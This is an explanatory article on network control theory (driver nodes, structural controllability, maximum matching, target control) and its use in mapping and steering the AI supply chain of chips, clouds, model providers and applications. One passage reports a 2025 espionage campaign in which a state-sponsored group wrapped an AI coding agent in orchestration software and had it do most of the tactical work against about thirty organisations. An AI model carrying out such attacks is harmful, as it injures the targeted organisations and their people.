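# Which nodes must be controlled to steer an ecosystem of AI systems

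## What does it mean to steer an ecosystem of AI systems?

An AI product usually depends on several organisations besides the one that sells it. A hospital's note-taking app may send each recording to a language model that another company trained. That company may rent its computers from a cloud firm, which buys chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The firms, the models and the programs that run on them form an AI ecosystem. A government, or a body that writes technical standards, may want to change how the ecosystem as a whole behaves, for instance by getting firms to test their products more thoroughly or by keeping some capability away from a hostile state. It has the staff and legal powers to act on only a few organisations or systems, so it must choose which.

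The effects of such a choice can spread widely. In a letter on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required one AI developer, Anthropic, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign staff inside the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for all customers, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The department ended the order on 30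 June, according to a timeline by the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert.

The department acted on a single company and changed what users all over the world could do. But its order covered only foreigners, and Americans lost access to the models too. Steering a network means getting a chosen effect, which is harder than getting a large one. Engineers and physicists developed network control theory to try to compute where an outside controller has to act to get the chosen effect.

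### The vocabulary of networks

A town with one flour mill, a dozen bakeries and about forty cafés can illustrate the terms. Each business is a node in the network. An edge is a directed link along which one node affects another. Edges run from the mill to the bakeries it supplies, and from each bakery to its cafés. The mill is a hub, a node with many more edges than most. A node's state is the number or set of numbers that describes its condition at a given moment, such as the weight of flour in a bakery's storeroom this morning. The state of the whole town is the list of all its nodes' states. An input is a signal that an outside controller applies to one or more nodes over time, such as the town council delivering flour to a bakery, or taking some away, on the council's own schedule.

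A node's downstream reach is the set of nodes reachable from it by following edges forward. The mill's downstream reach includes every bakery and café in town, while a bakery's includes only the cafés that buy from it.

The council can use reach to tell who an intervention will affect, but not how precisely it can be targeted. Suppose the bakeries are alike and the mill always divides its flour among them in the same proportions. By changing how much flour it adds at the mill, the council can raise or lower all the bakeries' stocks together, but it can't fill one storeroom while another runs down. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015), a review of the field, works this out for the simplest case, a hub with two followers, where any input to the hub alone moves the followers in a fixed ratio.

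A supplier is upstream of its customers, and they are downstream of it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses these terms this way for AI organisations and warns about loops. Customers' data often flows back to the model's provider, which uses it to improve the model. Every node in such a loop is both upstream and downstream of every other.

### From chips to applications

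Chips are the furthest upstream part of the AI supply chain, leaving aside minerals and electricity. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. A handful of mostly American cloud companies install the finished hardware in data centres and rent out computing time on it.

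Model providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, use that computing to train general-purpose models. Some keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) private. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models.

Most customers use a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The provider keeps control of the model, so it can change it, reprice it or turn it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't turn off their copies.

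An orchestration layer, software that routes requests among models, tools and agents, often sits between the models and the finished products. (An agent is a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task largely on its own.) Even crude orchestration software can matter a good deal. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group built an orchestration framework around the company's coding agent and used it against roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and thought the novelty lay in the orchestration and the volume.

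Applications are the products people use, from translation apps to diagnostic tools in hospitals. There are many of them, and most are built on a few models. Tanner and colleagues warn that an application can be "a thin wrapper over someone else's model", in which case the model's owner has the real control.

The layers differ greatly in market concentration. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squared market shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Usage of the leading models scored about 1,150, cloud computing 1,410 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. Some firms also work in several layers. Google designs chips, runs a cloud, trains models and sells applications, so anyone mapping the ecosystem has to decide whether to count it as one node or four.

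### Organisations, models and running agents

The terms "AI supply chain" and "AI ecosystem" can each refer to at least three different networks, and an argument about one network often fails for the others.

In the network of organisations, the nodes are companies, laboratories and public bodies, and the edges are relations such as supply contracts and investments. These relations last for months or years, and through them one organisation can influence another via intermediaries. In the data that Cen and colleagues collected, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. ByteDance is therefore downstream of OpenAI, and a government that wanted to affect this supply could approach either OpenAI or Microsoft.

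In the network of models, an edge runs from one model to another if developers made the later model out of the earlier one, usually by training it further. For example, Singapore's national programme built versions of its SEA-LION language model on Meta's open-weight Llama, then moved to Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers of the two models need not have a contract with each other. An edge records a past event, so if Meta withdrew Llama, models already derived from it would keep working, and only developers who had not yet started would be affected. An input to a parent model therefore reaches future descendants much more reliably than existing ones.

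In the network of running agents, the nodes are running programs and the edges are the messages they exchange. An edge may last only a few seconds. A thousand agents can run on one model, so one node in the network of models can correspond to a thousand nodes in this one. A map of organisations would have shown the espionage group of 2025, if at all, as another customer of Anthropic, but the group was dangerous because of the arrangement of software it ran.

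The meaning of "state" depends on the network. For a firm, it might be the share of its products that it tests before release; for a model, the rate at which it gives dangerous answers; and for an agent, the answer it currently favours. Liu and Barabási write that a controller ordinarily needs an accurate map of the network, a quantitative account of how each part behaves over time, and the ability to influence some chosen parts. Governments can influence some firms, but their maps are incomplete and they have few equations that describe how firms behave over time.

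### Four things a controller might want

People looked for good places to intervene in systems long before anyone computed them for large networks. Environmental scientist Donella Meadows's 1999 essay *Leverage Points* ranked twelve kinds of intervention, with changes to numbers such as taxes and standards at the bottom and changes to the system's goals near the top. Her list is informal and more about what to change than which node to act on.

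Which nodes must be controlled depends largely on what the controller is trying to do. The most demanding aim is to be able to move the system from any state to any other in finite time. Control theorists call a system controllable if suitable inputs can do this. The town council, for example, would need to be able to give every bakery and café whatever stock the council chose by a certain date, even if that meant one storeroom was full and its neighbour empty. Controlling the mill alone would not be enough, despite its wide reach. The council would need separate inputs at enough nodes that no two storerooms were bound to move together. The nodes that need their own input are called driver nodes.

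A council more often faces a bad habit that keeps itself going. Suppose the bakeries open late because customers come late, and customers come late because the bakeries open late. If one bakery opens early for a day, nothing changes. The pattern is an attractor, a state the system returns to by itself after small disturbances. Early opening might be just as stable once everyone had switched, in which case the council would have to push only until they did. Liu and Barabási treat this as a separate problem from controllability, with the example of moving a cell from a diseased state to a healthy one, and some of the methods they review use the system's own tendency to settle. The nodes to act on are those that hold the bad pattern in place, and they need not be the driver nodes. The same kind of problem would arise if each AI firm shortened its safety tests because its rivals did.

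Stopping a flow requires control of a node that the flow can't bypass. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a study of how states use the hubs of global economic networks against one another, named this the chokepoint effect. Whether a node is a chokepoint depends only partly on its market share. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds the cost of switching, the size of inventories and the time it takes to approve a new supplier or build new capacity. Even when a nominal substitute for a chip is on sale, switching to it may require rewriting software and retraining engineers.

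The controller must also have authority over the node. Farrell and Newman compared international financial messaging with the internet. They found that the United States had enough authority over the hubs of financial messaging to cut others off, but only together with its allies. It could gather information through the internet's hubs, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make those hubs shut other states out.

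The order to Anthropic was an attempt to stop a flow, and it shows how coarse that kind of input can be. In the short run, the company could only leave the models on or turn them off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) would call this a lack of "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to handle whatever gets in the way of a goal.

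A controller may also just want to watch. Whoever has authority over a node through which much traffic passes can learn a lot about everyone else, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The council could learn from the mill's sales ledger how much flour each bakery bought, but someone would have to look at the cafés to find out how much bread they threw away. The counterpart in control theory is observability, the ability to work out the state of the whole system by measuring a few sensor nodes over time. An input can affect only what is downstream of it, whereas a sensor can reveal only what is upstream of it or at the node itself, so the good places to intervene and to watch may be at opposite ends of a supply chain.

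The classic results of network control theory concern the ability to reach any chosen state, but governance rarely has that aim. No regulator needs to be able to put each of several thousand firms into an arbitrary condition. Export controls are meant to stop flows, and incident-reporting rules are a way to monitor what happens. A safety standard can be stable because firms keep it when other firms do, but someone has to establish it first. Chin and colleagues wanted a definition of control that would also fit teachers and political parties. They describe it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they allow a goal to be a set of acceptable states.

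The stricter notion is still useful because it sets an upper limit on the number of driver nodes needed. Inputs that can take a system to any state can also take it to the particular state a government wants, and Liu and Barabási note that control within a restricted range of states requires fewer driver nodes. But the limit applies only to reaching the state. The controller has to keep applying inputs to hold the system there, unless it would stay there on its own.

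## How does control theory find the nodes to control?

Someone could work out by hand how many driver nodes are needed for full control of a town of fifty businesses, but not of a network of a hundred thousand nodes. In *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási showed how to compute that number, and find a set of nodes that is sufficient, using only a map of the edges. They combined a test of controllability from the 1960s with a 1974 theorem about networks whose edge strengths are unknown and a standard algorithm for pairing things off.

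### The linear model and Kalman's test

The method assumes that the network obeys the equation

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here x is the list of the N nodes' states, and dx/dt is the rate at which each state is changing. The matrix A, a table with N rows and N columns, records the network's connections. Its entry a₂₁ is the strength with which node 1 affects node 2, and an entry is zero where there is no edge. The list u contains the controller's inputs, and the matrix B records which nodes each input acts on directly. A node's state changes at a rate equal to the sum of the effects of its neighbours and the controller. Each neighbour's effect is proportional to that neighbour's state, which makes the model linear. Few real networks behave so simply, but Liu and colleagues started with the linear case because it is the case mathematicians can solve, and because the controllability of nonlinear systems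 resembles that of linear ones in many respects.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman published a test for such systems in 1963. It uses a wide matrix made of N blocks side by side:

C = [B, AB, A²B, …, A^(N−1)B]

The first block of C shows where the inputs act directly, the second shows where their effects arrive after passing along one edge, the third after two edges, and so on. The rank of C is the number of independent directions in which the inputs can push the system's state, and the system is controllable if and only if this rank is N.

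Suppose a mill supplies two bakeries, with edge strengths of 2 and 3, and a council applies one input at the mill. The second bakery's stock changes one and a half times as fast as the first's, so three times the first stock minus twice the second never changes, whatever the council does. The system has three states, but the rank of C is only 2. If the council adds a separate input at either bakery, the rank rises to 3 and the system becomes controllable.

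The test is close to useless for large networks. It requires the strength of every edge, which nobody has measured for most real networks. It also only checks a given set of nodes, so finding the smallest set could mean trying all 2^N − 1 combinations. For the 297 neurons in one map of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, that number has 90 digits. *Control principles of complex systems* (2016), the journal version of Liu and Barabási's review, adds that even when every strength is known, the high powers of A produce numbers so large or so small that rounding errors can spoil the calculation.

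### Judging control from the wiring alone

In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin showed how to assess controllability without knowing the edge strengths. Lin called a system structurally controllable if at least one choice of strengths for its existing edges would pass Kalman's test. If one choice passes, almost every choice does, because the exceptions require an exact coincidence among the strengths that the slightest change to one of them removes.

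Such a coincidence can occur in the mill example if the two bakeries also sell to each other. An input at the mill alone can then control all three businesses unless a₃₂a₂₁² equals a₂₃a₃₁², where the mill is node 1 and the bakeries are nodes 2 and 3. These two expressions are equal if the bakeries buy from the mill and from each other on identical terms. Everything the council does at the mill then affects both bakeries in the same way, so if their stocks start equal, they stay equal. With almost any difference in their terms, the council can in principle set the two stocks separately, though a slight difference may require very large inputs.

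Lin proved that only two faults in the wiring can make a system structurally uncontrollable. One is a node that no input can reach. The other is a dilation, a group of nodes that is larger than the set of nodes and inputs with edges pointing into it. For example, two bakeries that get everything from one mill form a dilation, because two nodes depend on one. *Structural controllability of networks with dynamical nodes* (Commault, 2018) gives an equivalent condition that is easier to use. Every node must be reachable from an input, and it must be possible to cover all the nodes with closed loops and paths that start at inputs, no two of which share a node.

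### Finding driver nodes by matching

Lin's theorem only checks a proposed set of inputs. Liu and colleagues found the smallest set using a maximum matching, the largest set of edges in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node, though one may start where another ends. *Structural Controllability of Complex Networks Based on Preferential Matching* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2014) credits Commault with an earlier proof of the link between matching and control, but Liu and colleagues made it into a tool for large networks and used it on dozens of them.

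A node counts as matched if an edge of the matching points at it. The unmatched nodes are the driver nodes, so

N_D = max(N − |M|, 1)

where |M| is the number of edges in the maximum matching. If every node is matched, the network still needs one input, which is why N_D never falls below 1.

The theorem holds for the same reason as in the mill example. A node has a single state, so it can push its followers only in fixed proportions. It can make only one of them steerable, and the others need another source. A matching follows this restriction by assigning each source at most one follower and each follower at most one source. Nodes left without a source are unmatched and need an outside input. The matching edges form separate paths and loops, the shapes in Commault's condition, and every path begins at an unmatched node.

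Consider a path of four nodes, with edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. No two of these edges share a start node or an end node, so all three belong to the matching. Only node 1 is unmatched, so N_D = 1. One input can set all four states independently because it acts over time and each node responds to the history of the one before it. Driving a car is a similar example with two nodes, speed and position. The pedals act directly only on speed, but speed changes position, so the driver can reach a chosen place at a chosen speed.

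A star also has four nodes and three edges, but each edge runs from the centre to a leaf. The edges share a starting node, so a matching can contain only one of them. This matches one leaf, so N_D = 3. The controller needs inputs at the centre and at any two leaves.

The same count works for a town with one mill, twelve bakeries and forty cafés, if each café buys from one bakery and every bakery has at least one café. The mill can be the source for one bakery, and each bakery can be the source for one of its cafés. That makes 13 matching edges among 53 businesses, so a council that wanted full control would need 40 inputs: one at the mill, eleven at bakeries and 28 at cafés.

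For larger networks, the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm can find a maximum matching in at most on the order of √N × L steps, where L is the number of edges. N_D counts separate inputs, but a controller may have to apply the same input in several places. For example, if a town consisted of two pairs of shops, and each shop traded only with the other shop in its pair, all four shops would be matched and N_D would be 1, but the controller would have to apply that one input in both pairs.

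### What the method found in real networks

Liu and colleagues computed n_D, the number of driver nodes as a fraction of all nodes, for 37 real networks. They expected gene networks, which exist to regulate cells, to need few drivers, and social networks to need many, because people resist control. They found roughly the opposite. Gene networks needed inputs at about 80 per cent of their nodes or more, while several social networks had some of the lowest values of all. (Not every social network did. A network of trust among users of the review site Epinions came out at 0.549.)

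| Network | Nodes | Edges | n_D | n_D after shuffling that keeps each node's edge counts | n_D after complete shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 12,873 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.083 |
| US corporate ownership | 7,253 | 6,726 | 0.820 | 0.815 | 0.480 |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 0.325 | 0.287 | 0.396 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | 297 | 2,345 | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.003 |
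| Trust among users of Slashdot, a technology news site | 82,168 | 948,464 | 0.045 | 0.278 | 0.000017 |
| People in a manufacturing firm | 77 | 2,228 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The value for the manufacturing firm is 1/77, or a single driver node. Taken literally, this means that someone who influenced one person in the right way could bring all 77 people into any combination of states. The model doesn't limit the size of the inputs, and it leaves out the nodes' own dynamics. Commault notes that critics have questioned this omission.

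Some networks have so many driver nodes because their edges are spread unevenly, so a matching can include few of them. The US ownership network has 6,726 edges among 7,253 nodes. If no two edges shared a starting node or an end node, only 527 nodes would be drivers. The actual number is about 5,950, so a maximum matching contains only about 1,300 edges. Most of the other edges share a starting or end node with one of those 1,300. A hub with a thousand outgoing edges can contribute only one of them to the matching, the same as a node with a single outgoing edge.

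Formulas for artificial networks show the same two influences, density and unevenness. In a random network, where edges join nodes without any pattern, n_D is about e^(−k/2) when k is large, where k is the average number of edges per node, counting both incoming and outgoing edges. This is also the probability that a node has no incoming edges, and such a node must always be a driver. With k = 10, the formula predicts that 0.7 per cent of nodes are drivers. Many real networks are closer to scale-free, meaning that the number of nodes with a given number of edges falls off as a power of that number, which allows a few very large hubs. With the same density and an exponent of 3, the corresponding formula gives about 8 per cent. As the exponent falls towards 2, the hubs become linked to almost every node, and nearly every node has to be a driver.

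Liu and colleagues concluded that N_D depends mainly on how many incoming and outgoing edges each node has, and hardly at all on where those edges lead. They based this on the shuffling tests in the table. When they rewired networks at random but kept every node's edge counts, n_D usually stayed close to its original value. When they did not keep the counts, n_D often fell sharply.

The finding holds better for some networks than for others. For Slashdot, the edge counts alone predict six times as many drivers as there are. For the food web of Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin, they predict too few. The share of nodes that are drivers is 0.541 in the real network and 0.200 after shuffling. *Diversity of structural controllability of complex networks with given degree sequence* (Ghasemi, Pósfai and D'Souza, 2019) derives the largest and smallest N_D that a given list of edge counts allows. The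 minimum is at least the number of nodes without incoming edges, or the number without outgoing edges if that is larger. Hubs raise the maximum. The gap between the minimum and maximum can be narrow or very wide, so an estimate of N_D based only on how many suppliers and customers each firm has may be good or bad.

### Why drivers tend to avoid hubs

Driver nodes tend not to be hubs, although hubs hold many networks together and spread infections through them. Liu and colleagues divided the nodes of artificial networks into three equal groups by number of edges, and found that driver nodes were significantly more common in the group with the fewest edges than among the hubs. In the real networks, driver nodes had, on average, either far fewer edges than the average for all nodes or about the same number.

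A driver is a node that no matching edge points at, so a node with many incoming edges has many chances to be matched. Its outgoing edges don't help. In a star with three leaves whose edges point outward, the centre has no incoming edges and is always a driver. If the edges point inward, the three leaves are the drivers and the centre needs no input. The number of drivers, N_D, is 3 in both cases. Reversing every edge of a network never changes N_D, because a matching is still a matching when its edges are reversed, but it can completely change which nodes are drivers.

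Zhang and colleagues tested how much the direction of edges affects the number of edges that drivers have. They grew artificial networks by adding one node at a time and varied the probability that a new edge would point from an older node, which usually had more edges, to the new one. Drivers had far fewer edges than average when both directions were equally likely, but always had more than average when every edge pointed from old to new. In real networks, too, redirecting edges to run from well-connected nodes to poorly connected ones usually raised the drivers' average number of edges, with exceptions such as the yeast gene network. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2026) extends the comparison to networks in which one edge can join more than two nodes. Drivers again had fewer connections than average in networks dominated by hubs, but they had about the average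 number or slightly more in clustered networks and in "small-world" networks, which have mostly local links and a few long shortcuts.

Drivers tend to avoid hubs in some networks, but not in those where influence runs mostly outward from the hubs. The mill in the town, for example, is a hub that every set of drivers must include.

But the mill alone controls less of the network than its reach suggests. *Control Centrality and Hierarchical Structure in Complex Networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2012) measures how much of a network an input at a single node can control by counting the independent directions in which it can steer the network. In a network without loops, this number depends only on the node's layer, counted from the bottom. Cafés are in layer 1, bakeries in layer 2 and the mill in layer 3. An input at the mill reaches all 53 businesses but controls only three of the 53 independent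 directions, and it would still control only three if the mill had a thousand customers.

### Why there is rarely one set of drivers

A network usually has many maximum matchings. In the star, the controller could leave out any of the three leaves. If eight of the town's bakeries supply three cafés each and the other four supply four each, there are 12 × 3⁸ × 4⁴ ways to choose the matching, and the town has about 20 million different minimum driver sets, each with 40 members. A café that is a driver node in the set a computer happened to find may therefore not be one in millions of other sets.

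Zhang and colleagues showed how much the minimum driver sets of a network can differ. No fast method is known for listing them all, so the team wrote an algorithm that looks for driver sets whose nodes have many edges, or few. In a world trade network of 80 nodes, where the average node had about 25 edges, the drivers averaged about 10 edges in one minimum set and 47 in another. One of the sets contained no nodes with 20 edges or fewer, although two-thirds of the network's nodes were in that group. Earlier researchers had looked only at random samples of driver sets, which can reveal a tendency but not the full range.

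Each node has a fixed role across all the minimum driver sets. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of Bimodality in Controlling Complex Networks*, call a node critical if it is in every set, redundant if it is in none and intermittent if it is in only some. They proved that a node is critical exactly when it has no incoming edges. In the town, only the mill is critical. Finding the redundant nodes takes more computing, but it doesn't require listing all the sets.

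In dense networks, a small change to the edges can change these roles. Jia and colleagues found that, above a certain density, a network tends to fall into one of two conditions. In one, most nodes are redundant and only a small fraction can ever serve as drivers, while in the other, more than 90 per cent of nodes may belong to some minimum set. Networks whose incoming and outgoing edges follow the same statistical distribution are equally likely to end up in either. Reversing one well-chosen edge out of 2,228 in the manufacturing firm's network switched it from one condition to the other. It would be very easy to make an error that small when mapping a real network.

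Liu and colleagues also classify edges by the effect of losing them. An edge is critical if its loss would raise N_D, which happens when it belongs to every maximum matching. A redundant edge belongs to no maximum matching, and its loss changes neither N_D nor the possible driver sets. An ordinary edge belongs to some maximum matchings but not all, so its loss may rule out some driver sets but leaves N_D the same. Every edge in the four-node path is critical, since cutting any of them creates a second path that needs its own input. Every edge in the star is ordinary. Most of the real networks had few or no critical edges, and most edges were ordinary. A controller could therefore lose almost any single edge without needing an additional input, though it might have to move an existing one.

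Having many possible driver sets also helps a controller, which can look for one it is able to act on. If some nodes are off limits, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm can match those first and then find a minimum set without them, if one exists. A regulator with no authority over foreign firms would want a set that excludes them. *Optimized Control of Duplex Networks* (2025) deals with two networks that share the same nodes. Choosing a minimum driver set for each network separately and then combining the two sets often produces more drivers than necessary.

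### When the edge strengths are known

Lin's approach treats the strengths of the edges as independent of one another, but in some networks they aren't. If two nodes influence each other equally, the two edges between them share one strength, and in a designed system all the edges may have the same strength. The coincidences that Lin could dismiss as vanishingly rare are then built into the network.

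Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Exact Controllability of Complex Networks*, solved the problem for known strengths using the eigenvalues of the matrix A. An eigenvector is a pattern of states that keeps its shape as the network evolves without inputs, and its eigenvalue is the rate at which the pattern grows or shrinks. If several independent patterns share one rate, a single input changes them all in fixed proportion, so it can't steer them separately. The controller needs as many inputs as there are independent patterns with that rate. N_D is therefore the largest number of independent eigenvectors that any one eigenvalue has, called its geometric multiplicity.

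The two methods can disagree as much as possible when every node affects every other. In such a network of a hundred nodes, one driver is enough if the strengths are independent, but 99 are needed if they are all equal. This is an extreme case, because Yuan and colleagues found that in undirected random networks with equal strengths, n_D began to rise with density only when more than about 99.4 per cent of all possible edges were present. In sparse directed networks, equal strengths made almost no difference. For one set of random networks with 5,000 nodes, the exact method gave an n_D of 0.21584 and the matching method 0.21576. The two methods also gave similar results for real directed networks, except for food webs.

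Yuan and colleagues recommend the matching method for directed networks with unknown strengths, where it is faster and free of rounding errors. For sparse networks, their formula simplifies to max(N − rank(A), 1). Both methods remain in use. *High-order Knowledge Based Network Controllability Robustness Prediction* (2026), a paper on how well networks stay controllable as nodes fail, calculates the number of drivers, N_D, by matching in directed networks and from the rank of A in undirected ones. As with matching, the exact method fixes the number of drivers, but the nodes it selects can vary, in this case with the order of the calculation.

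### When only some nodes matter

All the numbers so far are for controlling every node. In *Target control of complex networks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2014) considered this typically neither feasible nor necessary. They asked how many drivers are needed to control a chosen group of target nodes without having to control the rest, and showed that the method for full control overestimates this number.

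For networks shaped like a tree, they proved that one driver can control a whole group of targets if each target is a different number of edges away from it. Suppose the council wants to control only one bakery and one café. The bakery is one edge from the mill and the café is two, so a single input at the mill can set both stocks, even if the café buys from some other bakery. That input could not control two bakeries, because they are the same distance from the mill. If the council's targets were all forty cafés, and each input went to one business, it would need forty inputs, as many as for the whole town. Target control needs few inputs when there are few targets or they are at different distances from the driver, but it may save none when many targets are at the same distance.

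For networks of other shapes, Gao and colleagues used an algorithm that builds a sufficient set of drivers step by step, though not always the smallest. They found that uneven networks, which are the hardest to control fully, are more efficient for target control than even ones. *Target control of linear directed networks based on the path cover problem* (Someya, Akutsu and Nacher, 2024) reports that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. The paper presents a fast algorithm for a restricted version, in which separate paths and loops must cover all the targets. The algorithm's drivers are always sufficient, but a smaller set may exist.

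Someya and colleagues tried it on two nervous systems. In the larval brain of a fruit fly, with 2,952 neurons, controlling one class of output neurons took 4.3 per cent as many drivers as controlling the whole brain. In a *C. elegans* network of 378 cells, controlling the muscle cells took 98.9 per cent as many drivers as controlling the whole network, even though they made up only about a quarter of it.

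## What do the networks of AI companies and models look like?

Every search for driver nodes starts from a list of edges. For the worm *C. elegans*, biologists obtained this list by tracing neurons under a microscope. Nobody can inspect all the contracts between AI firms, so researchers have had to reconstruct the AI networks from what companies and developers choose to publish.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built an early map of these networks, *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), by hand. Its nodes are datasets, models and applications, and an edge means that developers used one to make another. For example, edges run from LAION-5B, a dataset of web images, to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and from there to the image editor Stable Diffusion Reimagine. The map started with 262 nodes and 356 edges. By the time Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues (2024) described it again in a paper of the same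 title, it had 568 nodes from 117 organisations, and Britain's competition authority was using it to track the number of open and closed models on the market.

The team suggested that policymakers look for the map's hubs, such as ChatGPT, and scrutinise their security and safety. The map also had many gaps, where assets must exist but no one has published anything about them. The team called these the "dark matter" of the supply chain. For instance, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data.

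### A map of organisations built from the news

Cen and colleagues automated the work and mapped organisations instead of assets. They began with 36 model providers, from OpenAI and Google to smaller firms such as Krutrim and LightOn. They searched Google for each provider's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing", one month at a time, from November 2022 to October 2026. The searches yielded over 13,000 usable documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. A language model processed each document twice. It recorded the type and direction of each relationship between a pair of organisations, and whether the relationship was established, proposed or over.

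After removing irrelevant and unclear entries, the team had 100,079 reported relationships among 15,406 names. They merged the many variants of the same name, along with members of the same corporate family, so DeepMind, Alphabet and Gemini all became part of a single Google node. They then dropped every actor that appeared fewer than three times, and counted each kind of relationship between the same pair at most once a month. This left 4,520 actors, mostly companies, and 37,472 edges. The number of connected pairs is much smaller, because a lasting relationship produces a new edge every month. Microsoft and OpenAI, for example, have an investment edge in all 48 months.

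To check the language model's work, the team picked 50 relationships at random and compared them with the source pages. In 45 cases, the article's title, both names, the type of relationship and its status were all correct. The team could not check four others, for example because the page had disappeared, and in the last one the language model had marked a completed investment as proposed. The sample contained no clear case of an invented relationship, but the team did not check the direction of the edges, which any search for driver nodes depends on.

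### The leader changes with the measure

Cen and colleagues ranked the actors in several ways, using only established relationships such as supply, investment, ownership and partnership. Degree is the number of edges a node has. Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others. PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages, gives a node a high score if other high-scoring nodes point to it. A node's two-hop descendants are the nodes reachable by following one or two edges downstream.

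| Actor | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | Two-hop descendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,345 | 0.163 | 0.0436 | 1,773 |
| Nvidia | 1,163 | 0.120 | 0.0437 | 1,817 |
| Microsoft | 1,031 | 0.115 | 0.0339 | 1,737 |
| OpenAI | 981 | 0.086 | 0.0508 | 1,569 |
| Anthropic | 771 | 0.071 | 0.0409 | 1,598 |
| Amazon | 522 | 0.040 | 0.0144 | 1,660 |

Google leads by degree and betweenness, OpenAI by PageRank and Nvidia by two-hop descendants. Supply and investment edges run towards the organisation that receives the goods or the money, so OpenAI's high PageRank may mean mainly that important organisations supply and fund it, not that they depend on it. Nvidia lost its lead when Cen and colleagues counted only supply relationships, with 1,017 two-hop descendants to Google's 1,019 and Amazon's 1,018.

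Two-hop reach also hardly distinguishes large players from smaller ones. xAI has less than a sixth as many edges as Google but about two-thirds as many two-hop descendants, because a single edge to a hub reaches all the hub's customers.

A fifth measure, SpringRank, produces a completely different list. It treats each edge as a spring that pulls a supplier to one level above its customer, and finds the levels at which all the springs balance. Among actors with at least 50 reported ties, the chip manufacturer TSMC ranks highest in the supply network, followed by the chip designers Groq and Broadcom and three companies that run data centres, Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN. Buyers such as the US government and Uber rank lowest. When Cen and colleagues kept only the supply of models, Together AI, a cloud company that hosts many open-weight models trained by others, ranked highest. It may rank above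 the firms that trained them because hosting an open-weight model requires no deal that would make the news.

None of the six actors ranked highest by SpringRank is among the 15 with the highest degree. In relationships about AI chips, Nvidia has 238 edges and TSMC has 52, although TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips. Counting edges can't show that one of a firm's suppliers is much harder to replace than the others.

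The search method also affects which actors rank highest. The 15 actors with the highest degree were all among the 36 names the team searched for. The team had chosen those names because they were major model providers, so many of them would probably rank highly anyway. But a deal between two firms that are not on the list is included only if it appears in a document found by searching for one of the 36. The map is therefore much more complete around OpenAI than around TSMC or ASML.

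Cen and colleagues also looked for chokepoints. They used an algorithm to divide the network into communities of closely connected actors, then counted each actor's neighbours outside its own community. Google had 574, OpenAI 496 and Microsoft 459. The team concluded that the network would be sensitive to the failure of these companies. That may be right, but because more than 55 per cent of all edges run between communities, many flows may be able to bypass any one company.

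### How concentrated the network is

Cen and colleagues measured concentration using only established relationships between companies. They gave each company a share based on how many of these relationships it took part in, then used the shares to compute the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equally active companies that would produce the same score.

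| Type of relationship | Companies | Share of the most active tenth | HHI | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.020 | 51 |
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.054 | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.036 | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.026 | 38 |
| Supply of any kind | 1,705 | 79.2% | 0.025 | 40 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 0.012 | 83 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated, which is one reason many proposals for regulating AI start there. The figures are still low compared with those based on market shares. An HHI of 0.054 equals 540 on the 10,000-point scale, well below Akimitsu's scores for cloud computing and lithography. Cen and colleagues expect their figures would have been higher if they had weighted companies by revenue. Counting deals gives a chip maker's contract with a start-up the same weight as its contract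 with Nvidia.

They also report that concentration is rising. The share of the most active tenth fell during 2023 but has since tended to rise, and so has the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. They conclude that activity among the largest companies is growing faster than the fringe is expanding. But their third indicator, the equivalent number of equal companies, has also risen, which by their own definition means less concentration.

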